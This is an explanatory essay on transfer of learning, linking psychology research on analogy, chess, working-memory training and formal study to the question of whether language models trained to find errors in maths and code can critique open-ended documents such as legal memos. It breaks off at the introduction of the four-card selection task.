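# Does critique skill transfer across domains? Evidence from people and from language models

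## What transfer means, and why it matters for models that criticise their own work

Transfer of learning means using in one setting what was learned in another. Goldstone and Day (2017), in *Transfer of Knowledge*, add that the new situation has to differ from the old one and that the knowledge has to be of some use there. Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, largely because schools depend on it when they teach subjects such as algebra for use beyond the tests. Developers of language models now depend on it too. They train models to find errors in mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the answer. They and their customers then ask the same models to find errors in legal memos, medical advice, policy papers and prose, which no program can check in this way and which the model has often written itself.

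### What a critic has to do

Suppose a student solves x² = 5x by dividing both sides by x and writes x = 5. The step is valid only if x is not zero, but zero is also a solution, so the student has lost a root. Now suppose someone writing a legal memo argues that a supplier knew about a March deadline because its sales manager attended a meeting in February. The minutes list the manager as present but contain nothing about a deadline, so the evidence does not support the inference.

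A critic is a model that someone has trained or prompted to write critiques of an answer. In both cases, it must notice that something is wrong, point to the place (the division in one case and the word "because" in the other), explain the fault well enough for the writer to act on it, and leave the sound lines alone. Critique skill is the ability to do all four. The last matters because a critic that objects to everything will catch both the lost root and the weak inference, but will also waste the reader's time on errors that aren't there.

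The two cases differ in how anyone can find out whether the critic was right. Putting x = 0 back into the equation settles the algebra in a second, but there is no comparable check for the memo. One competent lawyer may regard attendance at the meeting as decent circumstantial evidence, while another may want to see an email. Algebra is a formal domain, where a mechanical check can settle whether an answer is right. Law, policy and prose are open-ended domains, where no mechanical check settles quality.

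Still, in both errors the writer relied on a condition (x is not zero, somebody mentioned the deadline) without establishing it. Training on thousands of algebra solutions should help a model criticise the memo if it learned to check the conditions each step depends on, but will not help if it only learned to look for division by an unknown.

### Why the training happens in mathematics and code

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a great many problems and receives a reward when a mechanical check finds its answer correct.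 The training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely.

Open-ended work has no such check, so developers often use a reward model instead, which is a model trained to score answers, often from human preferences. Its scores are easy to obtain, but they reflect what the human raters liked. If the raters overlooked the gap in the memo, the reward model will probably also give the memo a good score.

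Mathematics and code are therefore attractive, because rewards there are plentiful and hard to dispute. But a verifier usually covers only part of critique skill. A check on the final answer can establish that x = 5 is incomplete, but not that the division was to blame, and it cannot grade an explanation. So a critic rewarded only for verdicts gets no direct training in locating or explaining errors, even in mathematics. A developer who then asks for self-critique (a model's critique of its own output) on a legal question is assuming that skill transfers both from verdicts to full critiques and from algebra to law.

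### Near and far

Near transfer is improvement on tasks much like the trained one, and far transfer is improvement on tasks that share few surface features with it. For a model trained on algebra errors, getting better at spotting errors in geometry would be fairly near transfer, while getting better at spotting them in a legal memo would be far transfer. Kaminske's *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* places near and far transfer on one continuum, with plain learning (the same knowledge applied to the same problems) at the near end.

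The usual way to measure distance on this continuum comes from *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002). Barnett and Ceci attributed a century of stalemate over far transfer to researchers comparing unlike cases without saying how they differed, and proposed nine dimensions for describing any transfer task. Three cover content, or what the learner carries over, and six cover context, or where and when the learner has to use it. The table applies all nine to a model that trains on algebra proofs and then reviews legal memos.

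| Dimension | What varies | From algebra proofs to legal memos |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill (content) | A fixed procedure or a general principle | Some of each: a line-by-line routine, and the principle that a conclusion needs its conditions |
| Performance change (content) | Speed, accuracy or approach | Mainly accuracy: more real errors found, few invented |
| Memory demands (content) | Whether the learner must work out what is relevant or only carry it out | Partly lifted by an instruction to look for errors; the choice of check remains |
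| Knowledge domain | Subject matter | Far |
| Physical context | Place of learning and of use | No real counterpart for a model |
| Temporal context | Time since learning | Near: nothing fades unless further training alters the model |
| Functional context | Exercise or practical purpose | Far: from a problem with a known answer to a document on which a client will act |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Near for a solitary reviewer, farther in a conversation with a user who hopes for approval |
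| Modality | Format of the material | Fairly near: text in both, though notation gives way to prose |

People and models face different gaps when they transfer a skill. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, describes a student who learns basic genetics in class and, over the winter break, discusses with a relative what colour a baby's eyes will be. The subject is nearly the same and little time has passed, but the student has left the classroom, the purpose is no longer academic, and the student is talking rather than writing an exam. Most of those changes don't arise when a model moves from mathematics to law. The difficulty there comes almost entirely from the wide gaps in knowledge domain and function.

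Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating one overall effect size for far transfer is misguided. The same caution applies to any claim that critique skill simply does or does not transfer, since a model could carry over the line-by-line routine to contract law without having learned anything about what counts as evidence of knowledge there.

A weakness of the taxonomy is that someone has to judge the distances, and may do so after seeing the results. *Transfer* contrasts two studies of whether quizzes help students to use what they have learned. In one, students applied facts about bat wings to the design of aircraft wings. In the other, students failed to transfer what they had learned about one idea in evolution to another idea in the same section of a textbook chapter. The review rates the textbook case as much farther in knowledge domain than the wing case. That may be right, but few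 people would have guessed it beforehand, and a distance rating is a prediction only if the researcher records it before seeing the scores.

### Shared elements or general principles

There are two old, rival accounts of why learning one task should help with another. Edward Thorndike, whose experiments opened the field, held that it helps only to the extent that the two tasks share elements. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes those elements as specific facts and skills. For example, a child who can write the letters of the alphabet already has part of what writing words requires. On this account, practice teaches facts and skills that help with any task that uses them, but it does not strengthen reasoning in general.

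The rival account is that learners can draw a principle or a method from experience and apply it to cases that look nothing like the original ones. Charles Judd, writing in 1908, thought any experience could support such a generalisation.

The accounts lead to different expectations about the memo. If transfer depends on shared elements, training on algebra should help with the parts of legal review that algebra also involves, such as reading line by line, comparing each claim with what comes before it, and writing comments that name a location. It should not help with the parts peculiar to law, and its benefit should shrink steadily as the overlap shrinks. If transfer depends on principles, surface similarity should hardly matter, and the benefit should depend on whether the learner understands the principle independently of algebra. Varied training examples should then help a great deal,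 because they show the learner what the cases have in common apart from their subject.

In practice the two accounts are hard to separate. A defender of shared elements can count "check that every condition holds" as an element, which makes the theory compatible with almost any result. The theory can be tested only if someone lists the elements in advance. Neither account deals very well with the possibility that a learner has the right principle and could apply it, but does not recognise that the situation calls for it.

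### The general and the tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) provides the best-known evidence for that possibility. It uses a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays will harm neither. A neat solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they combine only there. Duncker reported that only 2 of his 42 subjects thought of this, both after prompting from the experimenter.

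Before the puzzle, Gick and Holyoak gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups and sends one down each road so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

In an experiment with 143 students, some read the story, were told it might contain hints, and could look back at it. Of these, 76% proposed converging rays, though some of their solutions were incomplete, compared with 8% of students who had no story. When the story was changed so that the general divides his troops for a parade, with no enemy to overcome, 49% proposed converging rays. So people can use a solution from a distant subject, and they do so more often when the two problems match in structure as well as in their solutions.

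The hint made a large difference. In a later experiment, students memorised three stories, including the general's, for what they thought was a memory test. After a short break, they tried to solve the tumour problem. Twelve students read an extra sentence saying that one of the earlier stories might help, and 11 of them solved the problem. Of the 15 students who did not get this hint, three solved it, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had really used the story. The two groups had remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 component statements. Twelve of the 15 students without the hint said afterwards that it had not occurred to them to use the stories.

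These groups are small, and the unprompted rate varies. When students had no distracting stories to memorise, 43% found the solution before any hint and 76% had it by the end. Pedone (2001) reports that in this line of work, typically about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% after the hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later replicated the advantage of the hint. There is little doubt, then, that the hint helps, but how much it helps is uncertain. *Transfer* divides successful transfer into recognising that old knowledge is relevant, recalling it, and applying it, and the students without a hint mostly failed at recognition.

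A user who asks a model to criticise a memo gives it part of a hint, that there may be errors to find, but doesn't tell it that the sentence about the sales manager has the same defect as a careless division. If models resemble Gick and Holyoak's students in this respect, which needs its own evidence, a model could know the right check and never apply it to that sentence.

Bad ideas also transferred in these experiments. In one experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Ten of those 24 went on to propose spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This does not work, because tumour and healthy tissue still receive the same dose. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including ones the students rejected, so some of the ten may not have believed in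 it. A critic runs a similar risk, because a pattern that marks a real error in algebra may suggest an error in a memo where there is none.

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, argued that people should notice an analogy more easily once they have formed a general schema from concrete cases, a mental outline that keeps the structure and leaves out the details of the stories. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested this. Of students who read two such stories and wrote down how they were alike, 47% solved the tumour problem unprompted, against 16% of those who only summarised them. When students filled in an unrelated questionnaire for half an hour between the stories and the problem, the unprompted rate was 11% with comparison and 10% without, no better than having read nothing relevant. After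 a week it was 7% and 6%. Since half an hour lowered the rates nearly as much as a week, Catrambone and Holyoak attributed the drop mainly to the change of context rather than to forgetting.

More intensive instruction overcame it. In the final experiment, 23 students worked through three examples and answered specific questions about the goal, the obstacle and the method in each. A week later, in what looked like a different study, 74% solved the tumour problem without a hint. This figure is striking but uncertain, because the experiment had no untreated group. The students could only be compared with those in earlier experiments, and the new wording of the problem drew attention to rays arriving "all at once". Catrambone and Holyoak could not say whether the third example or the better questions made the difference.

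Unprompted transfer is not always as rare as in the classic set-up. Christensen and Schunn (2005) let people get stuck on insight problems before they came across a relevant cue, and found that performance improved even though nobody had pointed out the connection. Gick and Holyoak had tried that order with the tumour problem and seen no benefit, with 35% solving it on first reading the story after an initial attempt and 41% when the story came first. Expertise also matters. Experts tend to sort physics problems by governing principle, while novices sort them by surface features, and Gick and Holyoak's students were novices who had met one or two examples. Their results show that people can fail to use a solution they already have, but not how often this will happen after long and varied training.

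### What a training study needs

It is easy to conclude wrongly that training improved a skill. Suppose a law school gives its students a ten-week course in finding errors in proofs, and the students then find 60% of the errors planted in a set of memos. To tell whether they improved, we need a baseline. If they found 50% before the course, they have improved by ten percentage points, but the gain could also come from ten more weeks of law school or from having seen this kind of test before.

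A control group deals with that. Researchers randomly assign students to the course or to a comparison group, test everyone before and after, and compare the gains. A comparison group that carries on as usual is a passive control, and it accounts for the passing of time and for practice at the test. But students on a special course also get attention from instructors, expect to improve, and may try harder at the final test, which could also explain a larger gain. An active control group does some other engaging activity, such as a map-reading course of the same length with equally keen teachers, so that expectation and attention are equal.

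The tumour experiments used both passive and active controls. Gick and Holyoak's passive control was a group of students who received no story. Their active control was ten students who took a break from the problem and memorised an irrelevant story, to test whether the break alone was enough to produce the solution. None of the ten found it afterwards, so the break could not explain the success of the others. A model has no expectations to raise, but any extra fine-tuning can change it, if only by making it more fluent in the test's format. The nearest thing to an active control is a copy of the same model, fine-tuned for as long on something unrelated.

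Studies use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common scale. The effect size g is the difference between two groups' means divided by the pooled standard deviation, with a small-sample correction:

g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the mean scores of the trained and control groups, s is the pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), and N is the total number of people. If 20 trained students average 66 points, 20 controls average 60, and s is 15, the raw ratio is 0.40 and the corrected value is 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student scores higher than about 65% of the controls. The size of g does not measure the quality of the control, so an effect of 0.39 against a passive group may disappear against an active one.

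Transfer is harder to measure for critique because a critic can both miss flaws and flag sound work. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Suppose a model reviews 100 memos with an error and 100 without. Before training, it flags 50 of the flawed memos and 10 of the sound ones. After training, it flags 80 and 55. Its hit rate has risen from 50% to 80%, but the share of its flags that are correct has fallen from five in six to about three in five. Much of the apparent transfer may come from flagging more memos of both kinds rather than from detecting errors better. A test with only flawed memos would not show this, and a program that flags every document would get a perfect score on it.

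## Chess lessons and working-memory training

People have long recommended chess to improve children's general thinking. Chess resembles critique because a player has to look for the flaw in a tempting move before playing it, and the opponent's reply often shows whether the player looked hard enough. If this practice made people more careful outside chess, it would give some reason to hope that training a model to find errors in algebra would also make it better at critiquing legal memos. Working-memory training tries to improve general thinking more directly, through exercises that target only the ability to hold information in mind while using it, which most reasoning seems to need.

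### Why chess looked promising

Chess players do better than non-players on tests of reasoning. Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017), in *Checking the "Academic Selection" argument*, carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. Across seven studies with 485 people, players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than non-players, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.26 to 0.72. The tests included Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes an abstract pattern. Psychologists use it to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Six of the seven studies matched players and non-players on education as well as age, so schooling probably doesn't explain the gap. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones, as Sala and Gobet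 (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*

These results do not show that chess lessons help, because children who already reason well may be more likely to take up chess, enjoy it and keep winning. That would produce the same gap even if the game taught them nothing but chess. Sala and colleagues acknowledge that they compared people who had chosen to play with people who had not, so their results cannot establish whether chess caused the gap. Likewise, a language model's high scores in both mathematics and law would not show that training in one had improved the other.

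### Chess lessons in schools

Early results were promising. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies with 2,788 young people who had chess lessons and 2,433 who did not. The overall effect was g = 0.34, with 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading, and longer courses had larger effects. An effect of 0.34 would move an average pupil past about 63% of the comparison group, which is a large gain for a few dozen hours of lessons.

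Only one of the 24 studies had an active control group, and the advantage in that study was 0.10 standard deviations. In the other 23, the gains could have come from excitement or expectation.

A stricter selection lowered the average considerably. In a later analysis, *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Aksayli and colleagues kept only studies that tested children before as well as after the lessons, used objective tests, and did not let children choose their own group. Only six of the 24 chess studies met all these conditions. With three additional studies, the average effect was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.27. Three of the nine studies had active controls, and their average was 0.05, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.25. Three studies are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but they give no positive reason to believe in one.

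The best single test is a trial in English primary schools, which Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2016) evaluated in *Chess in Schools*. The Education Endowment Foundation, which funded the trial, describes its design in *Chess in Primary Schools*. The trial included 100 schools and 4,009 Year 5 pupils, aged nine or ten. Experienced players gave 30 hours of chess lessons in place of subjects such as music or physical education. The researchers randomly assigned whole schools, so that chess pupils and comparison pupils did not share a classroom. They compared the pupils' results on national tests taken in June 2015, about a year after the lessons ended.

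*Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the study, reports no evidence of an effect on mathematics, reading or science. This is a strong result, partly because the comparison schools carried on as usual, so any boost from novelty or attention would have favoured chess. The year's delay before testing leaves open the possibility that the children gained something and then lost it, though a school that gives up music lessons for chess presumably wants a lasting benefit. The trial also tested beginners' lessons, so it cannot settle what ten years of serious play would do, and a randomised trial of that is unlikely.

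### What chess players learn

An experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) offers a good explanation for why chess skill should stay in chess. They showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces were scattered at random. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups of pieces and remembering each group as one item, not from an unusually good memory for objects on a board.

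Psychologists call these groups chunks. A simple example is a king that has castled behind three unmoved pawns. A strong player sees this as a unit and associates it with particular dangers, such as a rook arriving on the back row when the king cannot escape. According to Sala and Gobet, an expert knows tens of thousands of chunks. Much of what looks like deep calculation is therefore recognition, which draws the player's attention to the relevant parts of the board and the moves worth considering.

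This kind of knowledge is useful only where the patterns occur. Knowing about the back-row danger lets a chess player reject a bad move at a glance, but nothing in a legal memo will bring that danger to mind. Even within their own field, experts perform worse when they move outside their specialty, and Sala and colleagues cite work by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) as part of the evidence for this.

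This is Thorndike's theory of shared elements with a more detailed account of what the elements are. It has the same weakness, because it doesn't rule out that a strong player might also learn general habits, such as asking what the opponent wants before choosing a move. The English trial makes it less likely that children pick up such habits from 30 hours of lessons and use them in schoolwork, but its tests covered school subjects and didn't include finding faults in an argument.

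### The n-back task

Someone reviewing a memo uses working memory to remember what the minutes said while reading a claim that depends on them. People with better working memory also tend to reason better, which suggested that working-memory exercises might improve all kinds of reasoning.

The dispute centres on an exercise called n-back. The player sees or hears a series of items, one every few seconds, and must respond whenever the current item matches the one n places earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are P, K, P, R, K, R, the player should respond to the second P and the second R.

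1. P and K appear. There is nothing two places back yet, so the player remembers them and waits.
2. P appears. It matches the letter two places back, so the player presses a key.
3. R appears. The letter two places back was K, so the player does nothing.
4. K appears. The player has seen a K before, but three places back. The letter two places back was P, so pressing the key would be a mistake.
5. R appears and matches the R two places back. The player presses the key.

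After every letter, the player has to add it to memory, drop the oldest letter and keep the rest in order. In training, a program raises n when the player does well and lowers it when the player struggles, so the task stays difficult. In the dual version, the player follows two series at once, typically spoken letters and the positions of a square on a screen.

Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) trained young adults on the dual version and found that they improved on both the task and a test of fluid intelligence. The result attracted a lot of attention because many psychologists thought fluid intelligence was hard to change, and a few weeks of training on a computer task had apparently changed it. But the comparison group received no training of any kind, which was also a problem in the chess studies.

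Redick and colleagues (2013) gave one group dual n-back training, a second group an adaptive visual-search task as an active control, and a third group no training. People improved on the tasks they practised, but the n-back group did no better than the other groups on the intelligence tests.

One failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, particularly in a field of small studies. Sala and colleagues found that the typical cognitive-training study had about 20 people per group. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a more believable effect of 0.3, a study needs about 175 people per group, and almost none had that many. Small studies will therefore miss most modest effects, and those that reach statistical significance will exaggerate them.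 Sala and colleagues suspect that most of the significant findings are false positives. That is plausible, but it depends on how small the true effects are, which was the question in dispute.

### Near and far gains from working-memory training

Meta-analyses pooled the small studies but did not settle whether working-memory training transfers. Au and colleagues (2015) combined n-back studies and estimated a gain of g = 0.24 in fluid intelligence. Dougherty, Hamovits and Tidwell (2016) then separated the studies by type of control, and the gain disappeared in those with active control groups. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed working-memory training more broadly and reached a similarly negative conclusion about far transfer. Soveri and colleagues (2017) studied n-back training in healthy adults and found the clearest gains on untrained versions of n-back itself. Sala and colleagues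 count that paper among those that found no far transfer.

Comparing the effects side by side helps explain the different conclusions. Sala and colleagues recalculated the effects for four groups of people, using Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme's data for adults and for children with learning disabilities. In this comparison, memory tasks measure near transfer, and the other tests, which cover areas such as reasoning, mental speed and language, measure far transfer.

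| People trained | Memory tasks, all controls | Memory tasks, active controls | Other tests, all controls | Other tests, active controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing children | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Children with learning disabilities | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Adults | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Older adults | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

Gains on memory tasks mostly remain when studies use active controls. Gains on other tasks are small, at about 0.12 in every group of participants, and shrink further with active controls. Adults are a partial exception, with a gain of 0.09 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.17) that is just distinguishable from zero before any correction for publication bias.

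The memory gains could come from a larger working memory or from better technique. Someone who learns to group letters into threes will remember longer lists without having any more capacity, and the same trick works on many memory tests. Sala and colleagues favour technique because a larger working memory should have improved reasoning too, and reasoning didn't improve. This is reasonable, but the evidence that capacity affects reasoning is largely correlational, which makes it weaker than experimental evidence. Perhaps training did enlarge working memory slightly, but the extra capacity didn't help on a reasoning test taken a few days later.

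### The second-order meta-analysis

By 2019 there were separate meta-analyses for children and adults, and for chess, music, video games and working memory. Sala and colleagues combined them in a second-order meta-analysis (a meta-analysis of meta-analyses) to find out how large the average effect was and whether some programmes or groups of people really did better than others.

They built three models. In what follows, k is the number of samples.

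- Model 1 (k = 99) covers the effect of working-memory training on memory tasks, for the four groups of people in the table above.
- Model 2 (k = 119) covers the effect of working-memory training on everything else, for the same four groups.
- Model 3 (k = 233) adds six more sets of studies to Model 2: action video games, other video games, video games for older adults, music lessons, chess lessons, and games that involve physical exercise.

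They ran each model four times. They repeated the analysis using only comparisons with active control groups to account for placebo effects. They also repeated it with adjusted averages to account for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results and of researchers not to submit the others).

| Comparisons used | Model 1: memory tasks | Model 2: far transfer, working memory only | Model 3: far transfer, all programmes |
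|---|---|---|---|
| All control groups | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All control groups, adjusted for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, adjusted for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A small study reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will show larger effects than the big ones. To adjust for this publication bias, Sala and colleagues plotted each study's effect against its standard error, which is larger for smaller studies, and fitted a line. The line's value at a standard error of zero estimates the effect an infinitely large study would find. A second version of the method uses the squared standard error. They normally used the second estimate when the first was clearly above zero, and otherwise generally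 took whichever available estimate was closest to zero.

That last rule deserves some suspicion because it pulls every estimate towards zero. For working-memory training in typically developing children with active controls, the candidate estimates ran from 0.01 to 0.12, and the rule gave 0.01. For music, with one unusual study removed, the candidates ran from −0.20 to −0.02, and the rule gave −0.02. The rule lowered the children's figure but raised the music figure, so it does not always work against training. The estimates are also imprecise. For adults, the adjustment changed 0.09 to −0.01, but with a standard error of 0.09, so the adjusted figure is compatible with the original and with a range of other values.

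The average far-transfer benefit is tiny even without the adjustment for publication bias. In Model 3, the unadjusted average with active control groups is 0.04. Sala and colleagues also pooled all 134 of those samples in an ordinary meta-analysis and got 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07.

The claim of zero true variance needs more unpacking. Even if every programme had exactly the same effect, their averages would differ a little by chance, because each comes from a limited number of people. Sala and colleagues calculated how much variance chance alone should produce and subtracted it from the variance they observed:

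true variance = observed variance between averages − variance expected by chance

For memory tasks with all control groups, subtracting the variance expected by chance (0.0028) from the observed variance (0.0112) leaves 0.0084. About a quarter of the variance is therefore chance, and the rest reflects real differences, with children gaining more than adults. For far transfer across the ten sets of studies with active controls, the observed variance is 0.0021, less than the 0.0030 expected by chance alone. The difference is negative, so the real variance is counted as zero.

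They then used this result to adjust each average towards the overall one:

adjusted average = overall average + (real share of variance) × (original average − overall average)

In the memory model, typically developing children had an average of 0.45, the overall average was 0.30 and the real share was 0.75, so their adjusted figure is 0.30 + 0.75 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.41. In the final version of Model 3, the real share is zero, so all ten programmes, including chess, music and video games, receive the overall average of 0.00. Their ten zeros are therefore a single estimate repeated, not ten separate findings.

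The rule about choosing the estimate closest to zero matters more here than it did for the average. It brought the ten averages closer together, cutting the observed variance from 0.0021 to 0.0001. The variance was already no greater than expected by chance, so the conclusion holds, but the almost perfect agreement between programmes in the final version is partly due to the method. Failing to find differences also does not establish that there are none, especially when one of the ten averages rests on three studies and another on four.

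Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition", but they also say that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the people and programmes they examined. Their data support only the narrower claim. Nearly all of these programmes tried to strengthen a general ability through practice. Hardly any taught people an explicit principle and then asked them to apply it elsewhere, which is the kind of transfer Judd had in mind and Gick and Holyoak's hint made possible. The results are evidence against the idea that practice strengthens the mind like a muscle, but they don't settle whether people can learn a method of checking and use it in other domains.

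Sala and colleagues used only results from immediately after training, because so few studies had tested people again later.

### Music and the fairness of control groups

Active control groups can bias a comparison against the training being studied. Suppose researchers want to know whether music lessons improve children's grasp of the sounds in words. They give one group music lessons and another group direct practice with those sounds, then test both groups on the sounds. If the groups score equally well, it would be odd to conclude that the music lessons did nothing, because only the control children had practised what was tested.

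In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) found 21 comparisons like this in a later music meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet (2020). In 18 of them the control children practised the sounds of words, in two they practised reading, and in one they had art lessons before a test of visual form. Sala and Gobet had removed tests of musical ability, on which the music children would have had an advantage, but not tests of the skills the control children had practised.

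Sala and Gobet reported an overall effect of 0.18 for music, falling to 0.06 with active controls. Bigand and Tillmann removed the 21 unfair comparisons, then the studies that had not tested children beforehand, then seven results that distorted the average. This left an effect of 0.23, and the type of control no longer made a statistically significant difference. Sala and Gobet had also found, after excluding five unusual results, that the benefit vanished when researchers assigned children at random. When Bigand and Tillmann ran the same program, it flagged nine unusual results, and with all nine excluded, random assignment made no significant difference.

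The complaint about control groups is sound and applies to any study of transfer. It is less clear whether music produces far transfer. The 0.23 estimate combines studies with active and passive controls, whose results may differ even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Bigand and Tillmann also argue that far transfer from music can rival near transfer from language lessons, because children taught music did not do significantly worse in the 21 comparisons they had removed. But those comparisons came from only eight studies, and the confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.10, so the children taught music could easily have done much worse. Bigand and Tillmann conclude only that the evidence does not rule out a causal effect and that better trials are needed.

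They also think the 2019 second-order analysis has the same flaw and should be redone. Redoing it could raise the figure for music, but it wouldn't change the figures for chess or working memory much, because those averages come from other studies.

### Gains that appear later

The most serious challenge to the negative view is *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024), a study of 572 first-graders, aged six and seven, in Mainz, Germany. The researchers randomly assigned 15 classes to working-memory training and 16 to ordinary lessons, with both kinds of class in every school. For 25 school days, the trained children spent about half an hour each morning on Cogmed, a commercial program. Most of its ten exercises ask children to remember growing sequences, and none uses n-back. Eight involve positions and shapes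 rather than words.

The comparison children spent that time on normal lessons, mainly mathematics and German, so the training had to do better than the teaching it replaced to show a benefit. Teachers introduced the training like any other topic, and the children did not know they were in an experiment.

Berger and colleagues tested everyone before the training, about a month after it, after six months and after a year. As expected, the trained children soon did better on some memory tasks, by 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations on the main visual one. They showed no clear gain in geometry, reading or Raven's matrices at the first test after training, but after six months they were ahead by 0.24 standard deviations in both geometry and Raven's matrices. After a year they were ahead by 0.38 in geometry, 0.24 in Raven's matrices, 0.23 in reading and 0.33 on a task that required holding back an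 automatic response. They showed no improvement in arithmetic or sustained attention at any test.

Three years after the 25 training lessons, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to enter the academic track of secondary school. This difference is half the size of the 32-point gap within the comparison group between children whose mothers had a university degree and those whose mothers did not.

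These results conflict with the 2019 analysis less directly than they seem to. A study that stopped after the first test would have reported better memory and no far transfer, as most earlier studies did. Berger and colleagues suggest that the benefit takes time to appear because a child who can hold more in mind learns a little more from every later lesson. They estimate that gains in working memory account for roughly half to two thirds of the improvements in geometry, reading and Raven's matrices. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial because it relies on statistical associations between the gains.

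Some of these gains may be due to chance, because the researchers measured many outcomes at three points in time. When they corrected for this, the reading gain was no longer significant. Under a stricter correction, the gains on Raven's matrices were not significant either. They had secondary-school information for only 393 of the 572 children, although they lost similar shares of both groups. The teachers also knew which classes had trained and normally kept the same class for four years. If the programme changed how a teacher saw a class, that effect could have built up over time, much as a gain in ability would.

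Berger and colleagues reasonably argue that a placebo effect is unlikely to explain much, because general enthusiasm should have improved arithmetic and attention too. The exercises were mostly about shapes and positions, and so were the geometry problems and Raven's matrices, where the gains were among the most persistent. The trained children gained nothing in arithmetic, which also requires holding numbers in mind, but they had missed lessons in it. So even the best evidence that working-memory training helps elsewhere fits the shared-elements account fairly well, except for the task on holding back a response, which has little to do with shapes. This is one trial with young children, and its late gains need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

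## Studying mathematics, logic and statistics

Unlike most chess lessons and memory exercises, courses in mathematics, logic and statistics teach explicit rules. Several of these rules concern whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, which a critic has to judge. Formal discipline is the doctrine that hard study of a formal subject trains reasoning in general.

### Formal discipline and Thorndike's experiments

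*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) traces the belief that studying certain subjects improves reasoning in general back to Plato, who thought that even dull people became quicker after learning arithmetic. Roman teachers later added grammar to the list, medieval teachers added logic, and the humanists added Latin and Greek. In 1982, an article in *The New York Times* still recommended Latin and Greek for all high school students because those who had studied them scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of a college admissions test. As with chess players, the gap could easily exist because abler students choose harder subjects.

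Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the doctrine experimentally. They used "function" loosely, for anything from spelling to chess playing and reasoning. Their main method was to measure a person's performance at one task, train the person at another until they had clearly improved at it, and then measure the first task again. One trained task, marking every word on a page that contained both an e and an s, resembles proofreading. People marked words of other kinds before and after this training. In another experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and then estimated the areas of rectangles of a different size and shape.

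Thorndike and Woodworth found that practice on one task helped with another only where the two had identical elements, and they warned that getting better at one task could even make people worse at a similar one. They had only six subjects, but their poor results are still some evidence against transfer, because people usually improve a little just from taking a test twice, which should have made transfer look larger than it was. Like most of the chess and memory studies, though, their experiments tested practice rather than the teaching of a principle.

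In 1924, Thorndike tested the doctrine more directly by studying real school subjects. He compared pupils' progress on an intelligence test over a year in which they took different combinations of subjects, as Attridge and Inglis (2013) describe in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*. French, chemistry and trigonometry were associated with small improvements, while arithmetic, geometry and algebra, the traditional favourites, were associated with improvements barely above zero. These results undermined the claim that mathematics makes people more intelligent. But an intelligence test is a poor way to test a narrower claim, such as that geometry teaches people to notice when a step in an argument doesn't follow.

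### Logic courses and the four-card problem

Psychologists often study that narrower ability with the selection task, a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 4 and 7. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule "If one side shows an A, the other side shows a 4"?

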